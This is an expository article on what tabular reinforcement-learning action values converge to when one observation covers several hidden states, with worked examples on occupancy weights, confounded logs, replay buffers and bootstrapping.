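# What action values mean when one observation covers several hidden states

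## Hidden states, observations and the learners that ignore the difference

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to improve its choices by trial and error. Many of its methods keep a table of action values, which estimate how much reward will follow each available action in each situation. The theory behind these tables assumes that the program can tell apart any two situations that differ in a way that matters. Often it can't, because a camera image or sensor reading may be the same in two places that call for different actions. The program then has one table entry for both, and the value in that entry depends on the learning rule and on how often the program met each situation while it was learning.

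### States, rewards and values

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the learner picks an action a. The environment then gives a reward with mean r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise reading this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

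A delivery robot with a low battery stands at the entrance to one of two corridors, north or south. In the north corridor, driving forward brings it to a bay, and one more step puts it on a fast charger, for a reward of 10. In the south corridor, driving forward brings it to a storeroom, and the next step ends the run with no reward. From either corridor, the robot can instead turn back to a slow charger in the lobby, which gives an immediate reward of 4 and ends the run.

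The *return* is the total of the rewards that follow a given moment. Usually later rewards count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, driving forward in the north corridor has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A *policy* is a rule that picks actions, possibly at random. The *state value* v(s) under a policy is the expected return from s when the policy makes every choice. The *action value* q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy makes the choices after that. Each defines the other:

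q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over next states s′

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) q(s, a), summing over actions a

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. For the robot, q(north, forward) = 9, q(south, forward) = 0, and turning back is worth 4 in both places. A policy that tosses a coin between the two actions gives the north corridor a value of 6.5 and the south corridor a value of 2.

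In tasks that never end, a policy can also be measured by its *average reward*, the total reward divided by the number of steps, in the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. If the environment keeps returning to all its states under every policy, the average reward doesn't depend on where the learner started.

### Taking the state out of sight

Now suppose the two corridors have the same gray carpet and doors, so the robot's camera produces one image for both. The problem is now a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment runs as before, but the learner receives only an observation o. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), each state s produces observation o with a fixed probability P(o | s) that the learner's policy can't alter. *Agent-state based policies in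 POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses a slightly more general definition, in which the current state and action jointly determine the probabilities of the next state and the next observation.

The *hidden state* is the full state, which the learner doesn't see. *Aliasing* occurs when different hidden states give the same observation. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) gives an early example, in which a robot that can see only forward has to decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

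Hidden states still have action values when the agent can't observe them. As Singh and colleagues put it, the value of a state "does not change just because it is inaccessible". The equations above need a policy, a discount factor and the environment's probabilities, and they work whether or not anyone can see s. The only new restriction is on the policy. A *memoryless policy* picks actions from the current observation alone, so it has to use the same action probabilities in the north and south corridors. The coin-tossing policy already does, and its values are still 6.5 and 2. The robot can't look these values up, but an engineer with a floor plan could easily calculate them.

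When states are hidden, a memoryless policy can sometimes do better by choosing actions at random, whereas in an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is always among the best. Singh and colleagues give an example with two hidden states, one observation and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves to the other state, while the other gives −R and stays put. The actions swap roles between the states. A deterministic memoryless policy always repeats the same action, so at best it receives R once and −R at every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing between the actions with equal probability gives an expected return of 0, and a policy that could observe the states would get 10. Because R can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss from confusing just two states.

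A learner could also remember past observations and actions. Sinha and Mahajan call any summary of them that the learner updates at each step and uses to choose actions an *agent state*. The agent state might be the last four camera images, for example. With a memoryless policy, it is just the latest observation.

### Four update rules on a table of observations

An algorithm designed for MDPs still runs when it receives observations in place of states, and sometimes it works well. Four update rules cover most of what follows. In each, α is a small positive step size, r is the reward just received, and o′ and a′ are the next observation and the next action. Capital V and Q are table entries, while lowercase v and q are the true values of the hidden states.

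*Monte Carlo estimation* waits until the run is over, works out the return G that followed action a at observation o, and moves the entry toward it:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[G − Q(o, a)]

If α shrinks as one over the number of visits, the entry is just the plain average of all the returns so far.

*TD(0)*, the simplest temporal-difference method, keeps one value per observation and doesn't wait for the end. It uses the next reward plus the discounted table entry for the next observation:

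V(o) ← V(o) + α[r + γV(o′) − V(o)]

*Sarsa* does the same for action values. Its name spells out the data it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γQ(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

*Q-learning* replaces the entry for the action that the learner takes next with the largest entry available at the next observation:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, ·) − Q(o, a)]

TD(0), Sarsa and Q-learning all update an estimate from another estimate, a practice known as *bootstrapping*. Monte Carlo estimation does not.

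The rules also differ in which policy's value they estimate. Sutton and Barto distinguish the *behavior policy*, which chooses actions while the data are collected, from the *target policy*, whose value the learner estimates. The two are the same in an on-policy method but may differ in an off-policy one.

| Method | The entry moves toward | Bootstraps? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | the full return G | no | on-policy |
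| TD(0) | r + γV(o′) | yes | on-policy |
| Sarsa | r + γQ(o′, a′) | yes | on-policy |
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(o′, ·) | yes | off-policy |

(Monte Carlo estimation and TD(0) have off-policy versions too, which reweight the data by how likely the target policy was to take the same actions. The table lists the plain forms.)

The two types can disagree even when the learner can observe every state. In a grid world that Sutton and Barto describe, the learner walks from a start to a goal beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. One time in ten, the learner picks its action at random. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, because its target policy never makes a random move. Sarsa's values include the random moves, and it settles on a longer path away from the edge. While the random moves continue,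 Sarsa collects more reward because the Q-learner sometimes falls off. If the random moves are gradually phased out, both methods end up with the optimal policy. The disagreement in this grid therefore comes entirely from whether the values include the random moves. Aliasing is a different source of disagreement that is easy to confuse with this one.

### What the Markov property guarantees

Suppose that the robot always reaches the north corridor by a ramp and the south corridor by an elevator, and suppose for a moment that it can tell the corridors apart. Its table then has separate entries for (north, forward) and (south, forward). Every return that goes into the first comes from the same distribution, because in an MDP

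E[G | s, a, everything that happened before] = E[G | s, a] = q(s, a)

so long as the policy looks only at the state. Knowing about the ramp adds nothing once the state is known. The robot may visit the north corridor ten times or ten thousand times, and the average heads for 9 in either case. More visits make the estimate better without changing what it is an estimate of.

The same holds for the bootstrapping rules, since the probabilities of the reward and the next state also don't depend on how the learner reached the current state. Q-learning has a stronger guarantee. Sutton and Barto note that its estimates approach the optimal action values whatever the behavior policy, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The behavior policy affects only which entries the learner updates and how often.

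With one image for both corridors, the equation fails. The expected return given the observation "corridor" and the action "forward" is 9 if the robot came up the ramp and 0 if it came by elevator, because the robot's route is evidence about the hidden state. The single entry for "forward" now averages returns from both corridors, so its value depends on how often the robot visits each one. If half the visits are to the north corridor, the entry approaches 4.5, which is higher than the 4 for turning back. If only a third are, it approaches 3, and turning back looks better. Sending more deliveries to the south side of the building can therefore change the robot's preferred action, even if both corridors stay the same.

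(That tidy average owes something to the example. The bay and the storeroom look different, so a bootstrapping rule passes the right value back from each, and all the rules agree. When later observations are aliased as well, they need not.)

Some aliasing is harmless. If the corridors differed only in ceiling color, using one entry for both would be convenient. Sinha and Mahajan give conditions under which an agent state is as good as a true state. Whatever the earlier history, the agent state and the action must together determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next agent state. The robot's camera image meets the reward condition, since driving forward gives no immediate reward in either corridor. It fails the other condition because whether the next image shows a bay or a storeroom depends on how the robot got there.

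### Where the question came from

Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard named the problem "perceptual aliasing". The term appears in their conference paper *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990). *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) gives the full treatment, using a row of seven positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal pays 5,000 and the discount factor is 0.8, so under the best policy the third position is worth 2,048 and the sixth, which is closer, is worth 4,000. Whitehead and Ballard made these two positions look identical to the learner. When they held the policy close to the best one, the positions' shared value estimate fell between 2,048 and 4,000.

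Whitehead and Ballard then let the policy follow the table. From the fourth position, stepping back to the third now looked better than stepping forward to the fifth, because the third shared its entry with the much more valuable sixth. So the learner turned back. But it then seldom reaches the sixth position, so the shared entry falls until going forward looks better again. Going forward raises the entry, and the cycle repeats. They concluded that the learner would keep switching policies without settling. They attributed this to averaging values from different states of the world, and their remedy was to teach the learner to look around until it found a view that removed the ambiguity.

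Three years later, Singh and colleagues instead kept the learner memoryless and asked what unmodified TD(0) and Q-learning would learn. They proved that both methods converge when the behavior policy is held fixed, which removes the feedback that drives the swings. They also warned that Q-learning loses its best-known advantage, because its limit now depends on the behavior policy. In a companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1994) dropped bootstrapping. They used Monte Carlo to estimate a value for each observation and action, then used those values to shift a stochastic memoryless policy gradually toward a higher average reward. The method is guaranteed to reach a local maximum, though perhaps not the best one.

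A proof of convergence shows that the entry settles on some number, but not which one. The robot's entry under "corridor, forward" could settle anywhere from 0 to 9, and the robot's direction depends on whether the number is above or below 4.

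## Where the weights come from

The robot's entry for driving forward is 9 times the share of its corridor visits that are in the north corridor. That share is an *occupancy weight*, the fraction of visits to one observation that occur in one hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the weights and shows which parts of them the policy controls.

### Bayes' rule and the long-run distribution

Suppose the robot spends 10% of its time steps at the entrance to the north corridor, 20% at the entrance to the south corridor and the rest elsewhere. It then sees the shared gray image on 30% of its steps, and on a third of those it is in the north corridor. For any hidden state s and observation o,

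P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o)

P(o) = Σ P(o | s′) P(s′), summing over hidden states s′

The sensor alone determines P(o | s). P(s) is the long-run fraction of time steps the environment spends in s. It depends on the policy, because the policy's actions affect which state comes next. P(o) is the sum of P(o | s)P(s) over all states, so it also depends on the policy.

The long-run fractions have to balance, with as many arrivals in each state as there are steps spent there:

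P(s′) = Σ P(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summing over s and a

For a memoryless policy, π(a | s) depends on s only through the observation. Singh and colleagues assume that the environment keeps returning to every state under every policy, so the balance has only one solution.

A change in either the camera's observations or the robot's policy can change the entry for "forward". If someone hangs a sign in the north corridor that the camera detects half the time, the robot is in that corridor and receives the gray image on only 5% of steps. The north corridor's weight drops from one third to 0.2, and the entry drops from 3 to 1.8. Without the sign, if the robot took the ramp as often as the elevator, the weight would rise to 0.5 and the entry to 4.5.

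Singh and colleagues used these weights to define the value of an observation as a *true-value average*:

V(o) = Σ P(s | o) v(s), summing over hidden states s

(For action values, replace v(s) with q(s, a).) The statistical reason for using the weighted mean is that it has the smallest mean squared error of any single number standing in for several. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) describe the definition this way in *Commit to the Bit*, but they think it gives the wrong number for a learner that has to choose actions.

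Changing the policy therefore changes an observation's value by changing both the value and the weight of each hidden state.

### Two states and one observation

The two-state loop that Singh and colleagues used to show the benefit of random policies is small enough to solve by hand. It has states 1a and 1b and actions A and B. The correct action, A in 1a and B in 1b, gives a reward of R and moves to the other state. The wrong action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. A memoryless policy here is defined by one number, the probability p of choosing A.

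In the long run, the environment leaves 1a as often as it comes back. It leaves 1a when the policy plays A and leaves 1b when the policy plays B, so

P(1a) × p = P(1b) × (1 − p)

which gives P(1a) = 1 − p and P(1b) = p. With only one observation, these are also the occupancy weights. The mean immediate rewards are then

A: (1 − p)R + p(−R) = (1 − 2p)R

B: (1 − p)(−R) + pR = (2p − 1)R

| p | Weight on 1a | Weight on 1b | Mean reward for A | Mean reward for B |
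|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8R | −0.8R |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8R | 0.8R |

At p = 0.9, B looks better by 1.6R. The policy plays A so often that the environment is usually in 1b, where A yields −R and keeps it there, while B moves it out. The averages are correct for this policy, under which playing B yields 0.8R on average. But a learner that switches to B permanently is soon stuck in 1a, where every step yields −R.

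Looking further ahead makes the error worse. After B the environment is always in 1a, and after A it is always in 1b. A policy that plays A nine times in ten does well from 1a, so the later rewards also raise B's value. The gap between the two averages of the true values is 2(1 + γ)(2p − 1)R, or 3.04R when p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9.

At p = 0.1 the picture is reversed, and in general the rarer action looks better. A learner that kept switching to whichever action looked better would go back and forth, much as in Whitehead and Ballard's row of positions. (At exactly p = 0 or p = 1 the environment never leaves one of the states, and the other action has no data at all. Singh and colleagues avoid this by giving each action that stays put a tiny chance of moving.)

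### Runs that end

Many tasks end and start again. There the natural quantity is n(s), the expected number of visits to s in one run. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, build their theory on counts of this kind, which obey a similar balance:

n(s′) = P₀(s′) + Σ n(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summing over s and a

where P₀(s′) is the chance that a run starts in s′. The occupancy weight of s is P(o | s) n(s), divided by the total of the same product over all hidden states.

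It now matters which visits are counted. Suppose half the robot's runs start at the entrance to the north corridor and half at the entrance to the south corridor, where the floor is so slippery that an attempt to drive forward leaves the robot in place with probability 2/3. If the robot almost always drives forward, a run that starts in the north visits "corridor" once, and a run that starts in the south visits it three times on average. Driving forward is still worth 9 in the north and about 0 in the south.

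Every-visit Monte Carlo estimation records a return for each visit to the observation, so the south corridor gets three quarters of the weight. First-visit Monte Carlo records only the return from the first visit in each run, so the two corridors get equal weight. TD(0), Sarsa and Q-learning update at every step, so they use the every-visit weights, but the values they average can differ from the true values.

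A third set of weights discounts the visits themselves, so that a visit at step t counts for γ to the power t:

n_γ(s) = Σ γᵗ P(the state at step t is s), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, the south corridor's count is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. Some works, including *Policy as Data* (2026), multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1 over all states. This factor cancels when the counts become weights.

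| Visits that count | Weight on north | Weight on south | True-value average for "forward" | Where the weights apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit in each run | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4.5 | first-visit Monte Carlo |
| All visits | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | every-visit Monte Carlo, TD(0), Sarsa, Q-learning |
| All visits, discounted | 2/7 | 5/7 | 2.57 | the expected return from the start of a run |

Turning back is worth 4, so the choice of weights decides which action looks better. From the start of a run, always driving forward has an expected return of 4.5 and always turning back has an expected return of 4, and the first-visit average ranks them correctly. The discounted average instead indicates whether a slight shift toward turning back would help. Turning back one time in ten raises the expected return to about 4.68, because the robot sometimes gets off the slippery floor.

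None of the four update rules uses the discounted weights. The rules discount later rewards, but a visit at step 50 changes the table as much as a visit at step 1. Even algorithms whose derivation calls for discounted visits often omit this discount in practice. For example, *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) presents a method that fits its policy to stored data. The method samples past states uniformly because this was simpler and also worked well.

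First-visit weights can be misleading too. In *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, Pendrith and McGarity (1997) write the weight of each history h that leads to a first visit as p(h)/P, where p(h) is the probability of that history and P is the probability of visiting the observation. They point out that the return from the start of a run also multiplies the return after the visit by γ once for every step in h. The first-visit average omits this factor, so it gives too much weight to hidden states that the learner reaches late.

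In their counterexample, each run reaches a final choice after either one step or two, with equal probability. The choice ends the run and gives a reward that depends on the route. For example, their conditions hold with γ = 0.5 if action 0 gives a reward of 1 after the short route and 1.5 after the long one, while action 1 gives 2 and 0. The first-visit averages are then 1.25 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, but the expected discounted returns from the start are 0.44 and 0.5. Discounted weights, which put two thirds on the short route, rank the actions correctly. The discrepancy disappears when γ = 1.

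### When the action is a clue

All these weights belong to the observation and are the same for every action. That holds only if the behavior policy chose its actions from the observation alone. Using Bayes' rule once more,

P(s | o, a) = P(s | o) × P(a | s, o) / P(a | o)

If the behavior policy depended only on o, then P(a | s, o) equals P(a | o) and the fraction is 1. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) uses the same step for agent states to construct the averaged MDP whose values Q-learning converges to. If the behavior policy depended on more than o, its action is evidence about the hidden state, so each action has its own weights.

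Suppose the robot comes to a door that is unlocked half the time and looks the same either way. Pushing the door gives a reward of 1 if it is unlocked and 0 if it is locked. Going around gives a reward of 0.6 in both cases. The training data come from a human operator who drives the robot by remote control and has the day's list of locked doors. The operator pushes 90% of the time when the door is unlocked and goes around 90% of the time when it is locked.

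Among the logged pushes, the door was unlocked in

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

of the cases, so pushing earned 0.9 on average and going around earned 0.6. A robot that learns from these logs will push. It doesn't have the list, so it finds the door unlocked half the time and earns 0.5. More logs of the same kind would only make it more confident in the 0.9.

This failure is worse than the one in the two-state loop, where the averages were at least right for the policy that gathered the data. Here, a robot that pushed on a random half of its visits, as often as the operator did, would still earn 0.5 from pushing.

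A behavior policy with memory can cause the same problem without an extra sensor. In the two-state loop, a policy that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B. Once synchronized with the states, it takes A only in 1a and B only in 1b, and receives R at every step. Its logs contain one observation and two actions that both appear to yield R, although a memoryless policy can't average more than 0 per step in this loop.

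Statisticians call a hidden variable that influences both the choice of action and its outcome a *confounder*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between observational and interventional probabilities. Observational probabilities describe what followed when the operator chose to push, while interventional probabilities describe what would follow if something made the robot push regardless of the door. Evaluating a learner's own policy requires interventional probabilities, but ordinary averages over logs are observational.

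Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, set up the problem for POMDPs. Their behavior policy acts on the hidden state, and the policy to evaluate acts on the history of observations and actions. In one of their examples, a physician tends to prescribe a drug to wealthier patients, who can afford it and who also do better whatever they take. If the records leave out wealth, the drug looks more effective than it is. In another, tired drivers have more accidents and also drive more slowly, so a system that learns from traffic cameras could rate fast driving as safe.

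The standard way to evaluate one policy with another's data is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each logged return by the new policy's probability of taking the logged actions divided by the old policy's. In the door example, dividing by the operator's probability of pushing given the state of the lock gives the correct value of 0.5 for always pushing. But a log of images and actions shows only that the operator pushed half the time overall, and dividing by one half gives 0.9 again.

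Tennenholtz and colleagues show that errors of this kind can be arbitrarily large. Their example has six hidden states, two observations, and a parameter that sets the size of some rewards. With that parameter at 0.5 and γ = 0.9, their formulas put the behavior policy's true value at about 0.59 and the new policy's at 0.12. Importance sampling estimates the new policy's value at 0.62, which makes it look slightly better than the behavior policy. They also simulated a doctor whose mood and private impression of the patient affect both treatment and outcome, with ten million runs of four steps each. In a typical version, the bias grew with the influence of these hidden factors, and past a moderate level importance sampling gave the new policy a higher value than the doctor's. In another version, which they found by deliberate search, importance sampling stayed unbiased despite the confounding.

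No method that uses only the door log can determine whether pushing is the better choice. A second building would produce exactly the same log if pushing worked there 90% of the time for no discoverable reason and the operator chose by tossing a coin. In that building, pushing really would be the better choice. This is why *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) says that evaluating a policy from such data requires further assumptions or extra variables.

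One option is to find stand-ins for the hidden state. Tennenholtz and colleagues use the observations before and after an action as two separate views of it. Their first theorem recovers the new policy's exact value if certain matrices of observation probabilities are invertible and there are at least as many observations as hidden states. Plain aliasing breaks the second condition because several states share one image. Their other model avoids this problem by adding a separate noisy signal about the hidden part, such as the doctor's written notes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) also uses stand-ins, to work out the rewards a new policy would receive.

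The other option is to accept a range for each action's value. The operator pushed on half the visits and got an average reward of 0.9. On the other half, pushing could have given any reward from 0 to 1, so always pushing is worth between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, always going around is worth between 0.3 and 0.8. Sensitivity analysis, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews, narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden variables' influence can be.

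*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) builds a learner that uses the lower end of the range. For the action the demonstrator took, the learner makes the usual Q-learning update. For every other action, it assumes the worst possible reward and the worst next state. This gives a lower bound on the optimal value, but it may not rank the actions well. At the door, the lower bounds are 0.45 for pushing and 0.3 for going around, so this learner would also push, and would earn 0.5 when it could have earned 0.6.

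It did much better on video games. In twelve Atari games, Li and colleagues hid parts of the screen that the demonstrator used. In Pong, for example, they hid the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the center only when the opponent was in a corner, so center shots looked better in the data than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, an ordinary deep Q-network that learned from the demonstrator averaged 0.10 over the twelve games, and their method averaged 1.04.

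Confounding probably doesn't explain all of that difference. A third network played the masked games itself, so its data had no confounding, but it averaged only 0.13 after the same million steps. Li and colleagues report that such networks usually began to improve after about three million steps. Their method also updates every action at each step and makes pessimistic estimates for actions the demonstrator didn't take, and both features might help with ordinary data.

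### What a replay buffer mixes

Even a learner that gathers its own data often doesn't learn from its current policy alone. Many deep reinforcement learning systems keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which they draw random samples for their updates. The policy changes as learning goes on, so the buffer holds steps from many policies. If a fraction wᵢ of the samples come from policy i, the weights are

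P(s | o) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(o) Pᵢ(s | o) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(o), summing over policies i

where Pᵢ gives the long-run probabilities under policy i. Each policy contributes its own occupancy weights, in proportion to how often it visited the observation. A policy that filled half the buffer but seldom entered a corridor has little say in the corridor's entry.

Returns differ between policies too. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* shows that, for a learner that sees the full state, a value fitted to the returns in the buffer is an average of the old policies' values for that state, again weighted by how often each policy visited it. With aliasing, the average is over both policies and hidden states.

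A buffer can also make the weights depend on the action, even if every policy in it was memoryless. Take the two-state loop, and suppose that half the samples come from a policy with p = 0.9 and half from one with p = 0.1. Overall, each state has a weight of one half and each action makes up half the samples. But most of the A's come from the policy that plays A nine times in ten, and that policy spends most of its time in 1b. Among the samples with A, the weight on 1a is

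(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.18

and among those with B it is 0.82. Both actions have a mean reward of −0.64R. A single policy that plays A half the time also has equal weights on the two states, but under it both actions average 0.

A theorem by Laroche and colleagues helps explain this. Under mild conditions, a single policy that chooses actions from the current state can reproduce the visit counts of any mixture of policies, or of any policy with memory. In a POMDP, the current state is the hidden state. In the loop, this single policy would play A 18% of the time in 1a and 82% of the time in 1b. A memoryless policy that sees only observations can't do that, because 1a and 1b share an observation. To a learner with aliased observations, the buffer looks as if it came from a demonstrator who can see the hidden state but, in this case, uses it poorly.

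Real buffers mix data from far more than two policies. In *Live in the Moment* (2022), each policy acts for 250 steps, so 50,000 steps come from 200 policies. The buffer in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* holds 50,000 steps and gains about 2,000 per round, so its data come from roughly 25 policies. *Live in the Moment* also includes plots for two simulated robots, which show that policies from different stages of training visit very different states and actions.

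When several agents learn together, the other agents' policies are also hidden from each learner, and they keep changing. Old samples then reflect policies that the other agents no longer follow. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that earlier work had kept replay buffers short or avoided them. It proposes storing the other agents' action probabilities with each step and using them to reweight old data. The calculation is fairly simple if the learner sees the true state and much harder if it doesn't.

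The fractions wᵢ also depend on how the learner draws its samples. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares several samplers, including uniform draws and schemes that favor recent steps. Even when the samplers draw data of the same average age, they spread their draws over the buffer differently. This would not change the values a Q-learning table converges to if states were fully visible, but it can with aliasing. Suppose the policy with p = 0.1 is the newer of the two in the loop's buffer, and the learner draws that policy's steps three times as often as the older ones. The mean reward for A rises from −0.64R to −0.4R, and the mean for B falls to about −0.74R. This breaks the tie in favor of A, although the buffer holds the same steps as before.

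## What a bootstrapped estimate converges to

Occupancy weights determine how much each hidden state counts toward a table entry, but the learning rule determines what each state contributes. In Monte Carlo estimation, every visit contributes the return that actually followed it, so the entry tends to the weighted average of the hidden states' true values. In TD(0), Sarsa and Q-learning, each visit combines one actual reward with the table's estimate for the next observation. If that observation is aliased too, its estimate already mixes values from several hidden states, and the entry can settle at something other than the true-value average.

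### Averaging values and averaging dynamics

Suppose a fixed memoryless policy π gathers the data. The Monte Carlo entry then tends to Σ P(s | o) q(s, a), summing over hidden states s. Written out one step further, this is

Σ P(s | o) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

Sarsa's update involves the same rewards and the same next states, but the learner can't look up v(s′). It receives an observation o′ and uses the table's value for that observation, V(o′) = Σ π(a′ | o′) Q(o′, a′). Its entry therefore settles where

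Q(o, a) = Σ P(s | o) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ P(o′ | s′) V(o′)]

The only difference is that V(o′) replaces v(s′). Monte Carlo estimation averages over hidden states once, while a bootstrapping rule averages again at every later observation, as if the environment drew a new hidden state each time.

Collecting the terms gives a reward function and a transition function on observations:

r̄(o, a) = Σ P(s | o) r(s, a), summing over s

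P̄(o′ | o, a) = Σ P(s | o) P(s′ | s, a) P(o′ | s′), summing over s and s′

These two functions define the *averaged MDP*, a fictitious Markov decision process whose states are the observations. The limits of the three bootstrapping rules all solve a Bellman equation in it, meaning an equation that ties each value to the next reward and the values one step later:

TD(0): V(o) = Σ π(a | o) [r̄(o, a) + γ Σ P̄(o′ | o, a) V(o′)]

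Sarsa: Q(o, a) = r̄(o, a) + γ Σ P̄(o′ | o, a) Σ π(a′ | o′) Q(o′, a′)

Q-learning: Q(o, a) = r̄(o, a) + γ Σ P̄(o′ | o, a) max Q(o′, ·)

In the Q-learning equation, the weights in r̄ and P̄ still come from the behavior policy, even though the maximum corresponds to the greedy policy, which may never have been used to choose actions.

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, set the two kinds of limit side by side. They call the averaged MDP the "effective MDP". In their description, Monte Carlo projects the hidden states' values onto the observations, while TD(0) projects the model itself and then computes values in the projected model. (They discount the visits when they compute the weights, which a table updated at every step doesn't do, but the equations have the same form.)

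The two limits are the same for the delivery robot because the bay and the storeroom look different, so V(o′) equals v(s′). If a third of its corridor visits are in the north, "forward" leads to the bay with probability 1/3 in the averaged MDP, and the entry is 3 under either kind of rule.

### Sutton's six states

Singh and colleagues show what happens when the next observation is aliased, using an example that Richard Sutton gave them. The environment has six states, labeled 1, 2, 3, 4a, 4b and 5. State 1 leads to 2 or 3 with equal probability. State 2 always leads to 4a, and state 3 always leads to 4b. The learner can't tell 4a from 4b, and both lead to 5. Leaving 4a gives a reward of 2, and all other rewards are zero.

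With γ = 0.9, and with state 5 taken as the end of a run, the limits are:

| Observation | Monte Carlo | TD(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Observation 2 reliably leads to a payoff of 2 after one more step, and observation 3 never does. TD(0) gives them the same value because both lead to observation 4 with no immediate reward, and the table has only one value for observation 4. That value is a correct average, but the values for observations 2 and 3 are wrong, even though each of these observations identifies its hidden state perfectly.

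This leads to a bad decision if we change the example slightly, so that the learner chooses at state 1 between going to 2 and going to 3, with an immediate reward of 0.1 for going to 3. The true values are 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 for the first choice and 0.1 for the second. Q-learning's estimates are 0.81V(4) for the first and 0.1 + 0.81V(4) for the second, so it ranks the second higher by 0.1. A different exploring policy would change V(4), but it would change both entries equally, so better-chosen weights can't fix the ranking. Monte Carlo estimation ranks the choices correctly under any policy that tries both routes.

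TD(λ) is a family of methods that connects TD(0) to Monte Carlo estimation. It mixes updates that use the table's estimate after one step, two steps and so on, and a larger λ gives more weight to longer stretches of actual reward. For tasks that finish, TD(1) is equivalent to Monte Carlo estimation if its updates are held until the end of the run. In Sutton's example, the limits for observations 2 and 3 are 0.9(1 + λ) and 0.9(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 they are 1.35 and 0.45, which are in the right order but are still not the right values. Singh and colleagues make the same point about every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

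*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) has a similar example with two doors, one to a treasure and one to a tiger. The doors are labeled on the outside, but both rooms are dark inside. Under a policy that always enters, the bootstrapped limit for either door is γ/(2(1 − γ)), or 4.5 when γ = 0.9. The paper calls the difference between such a limit and the true value *aliasing bias*. The bootstrapped values are wrong even though memory wouldn't improve the best policy, since the labels are enough to choose well.

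### When an observation leads back to itself

Bootstrapping isn't always the worse of the two. In the robot example with a slippery floor in the south corridor, driving forward there fails two times in three. When a quarter of the robot's corridor visits were in the north, the true values of "forward" averaged 2.25 over all visits.

In the averaged MDP, driving forward leads to the bay with probability 1/4, to the storeroom with probability 1/4 and back to "corridor" with probability 1/2. The bootstrapped value solves

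V = 0.9 × (1/4 × 10 + 1/2 × V)

which gives V = 2.25/0.55, or about 4.09. That is nearly twice the true-value average. It is also more than the 4 for turning back, so Sarsa and Q-learning favor driving forward while every-visit Monte Carlo estimation favors turning back.

The extra value arises because the averaged MDP gives the robot a new one-in-four chance of being in the north corridor after each slip, even though the robot slips only in the south. This error happens to move the estimate toward 4.5, the expected return from the start of a run when the robot always drives forward. This is the entrance average, the target that Eberhard and colleagues prefer. Always driving forward is better than always turning back in this example, so the bootstrapped entry ranks those two policies correctly, while the more faithful average does not.

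### How often the two limits differ

Allen and colleagues measure this gap as the distance between the action values that TD(λ) reaches for two different settings of λ. In an ordinary MDP, the gap is zero for every policy. They proved that in a POMDP, if one memoryless policy has a nonzero gap, then almost all of them do. The exceptions have measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy has probability zero of being one.

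One illustration is a T-shaped maze. A color at the start shows which arm holds the goal, and the learner walks down a corridor of identical squares to the junction. In the real maze, going up from the junction always reaches the goal after one starting color and never after the other, but in the averaged MDP it reaches the goal half the time.

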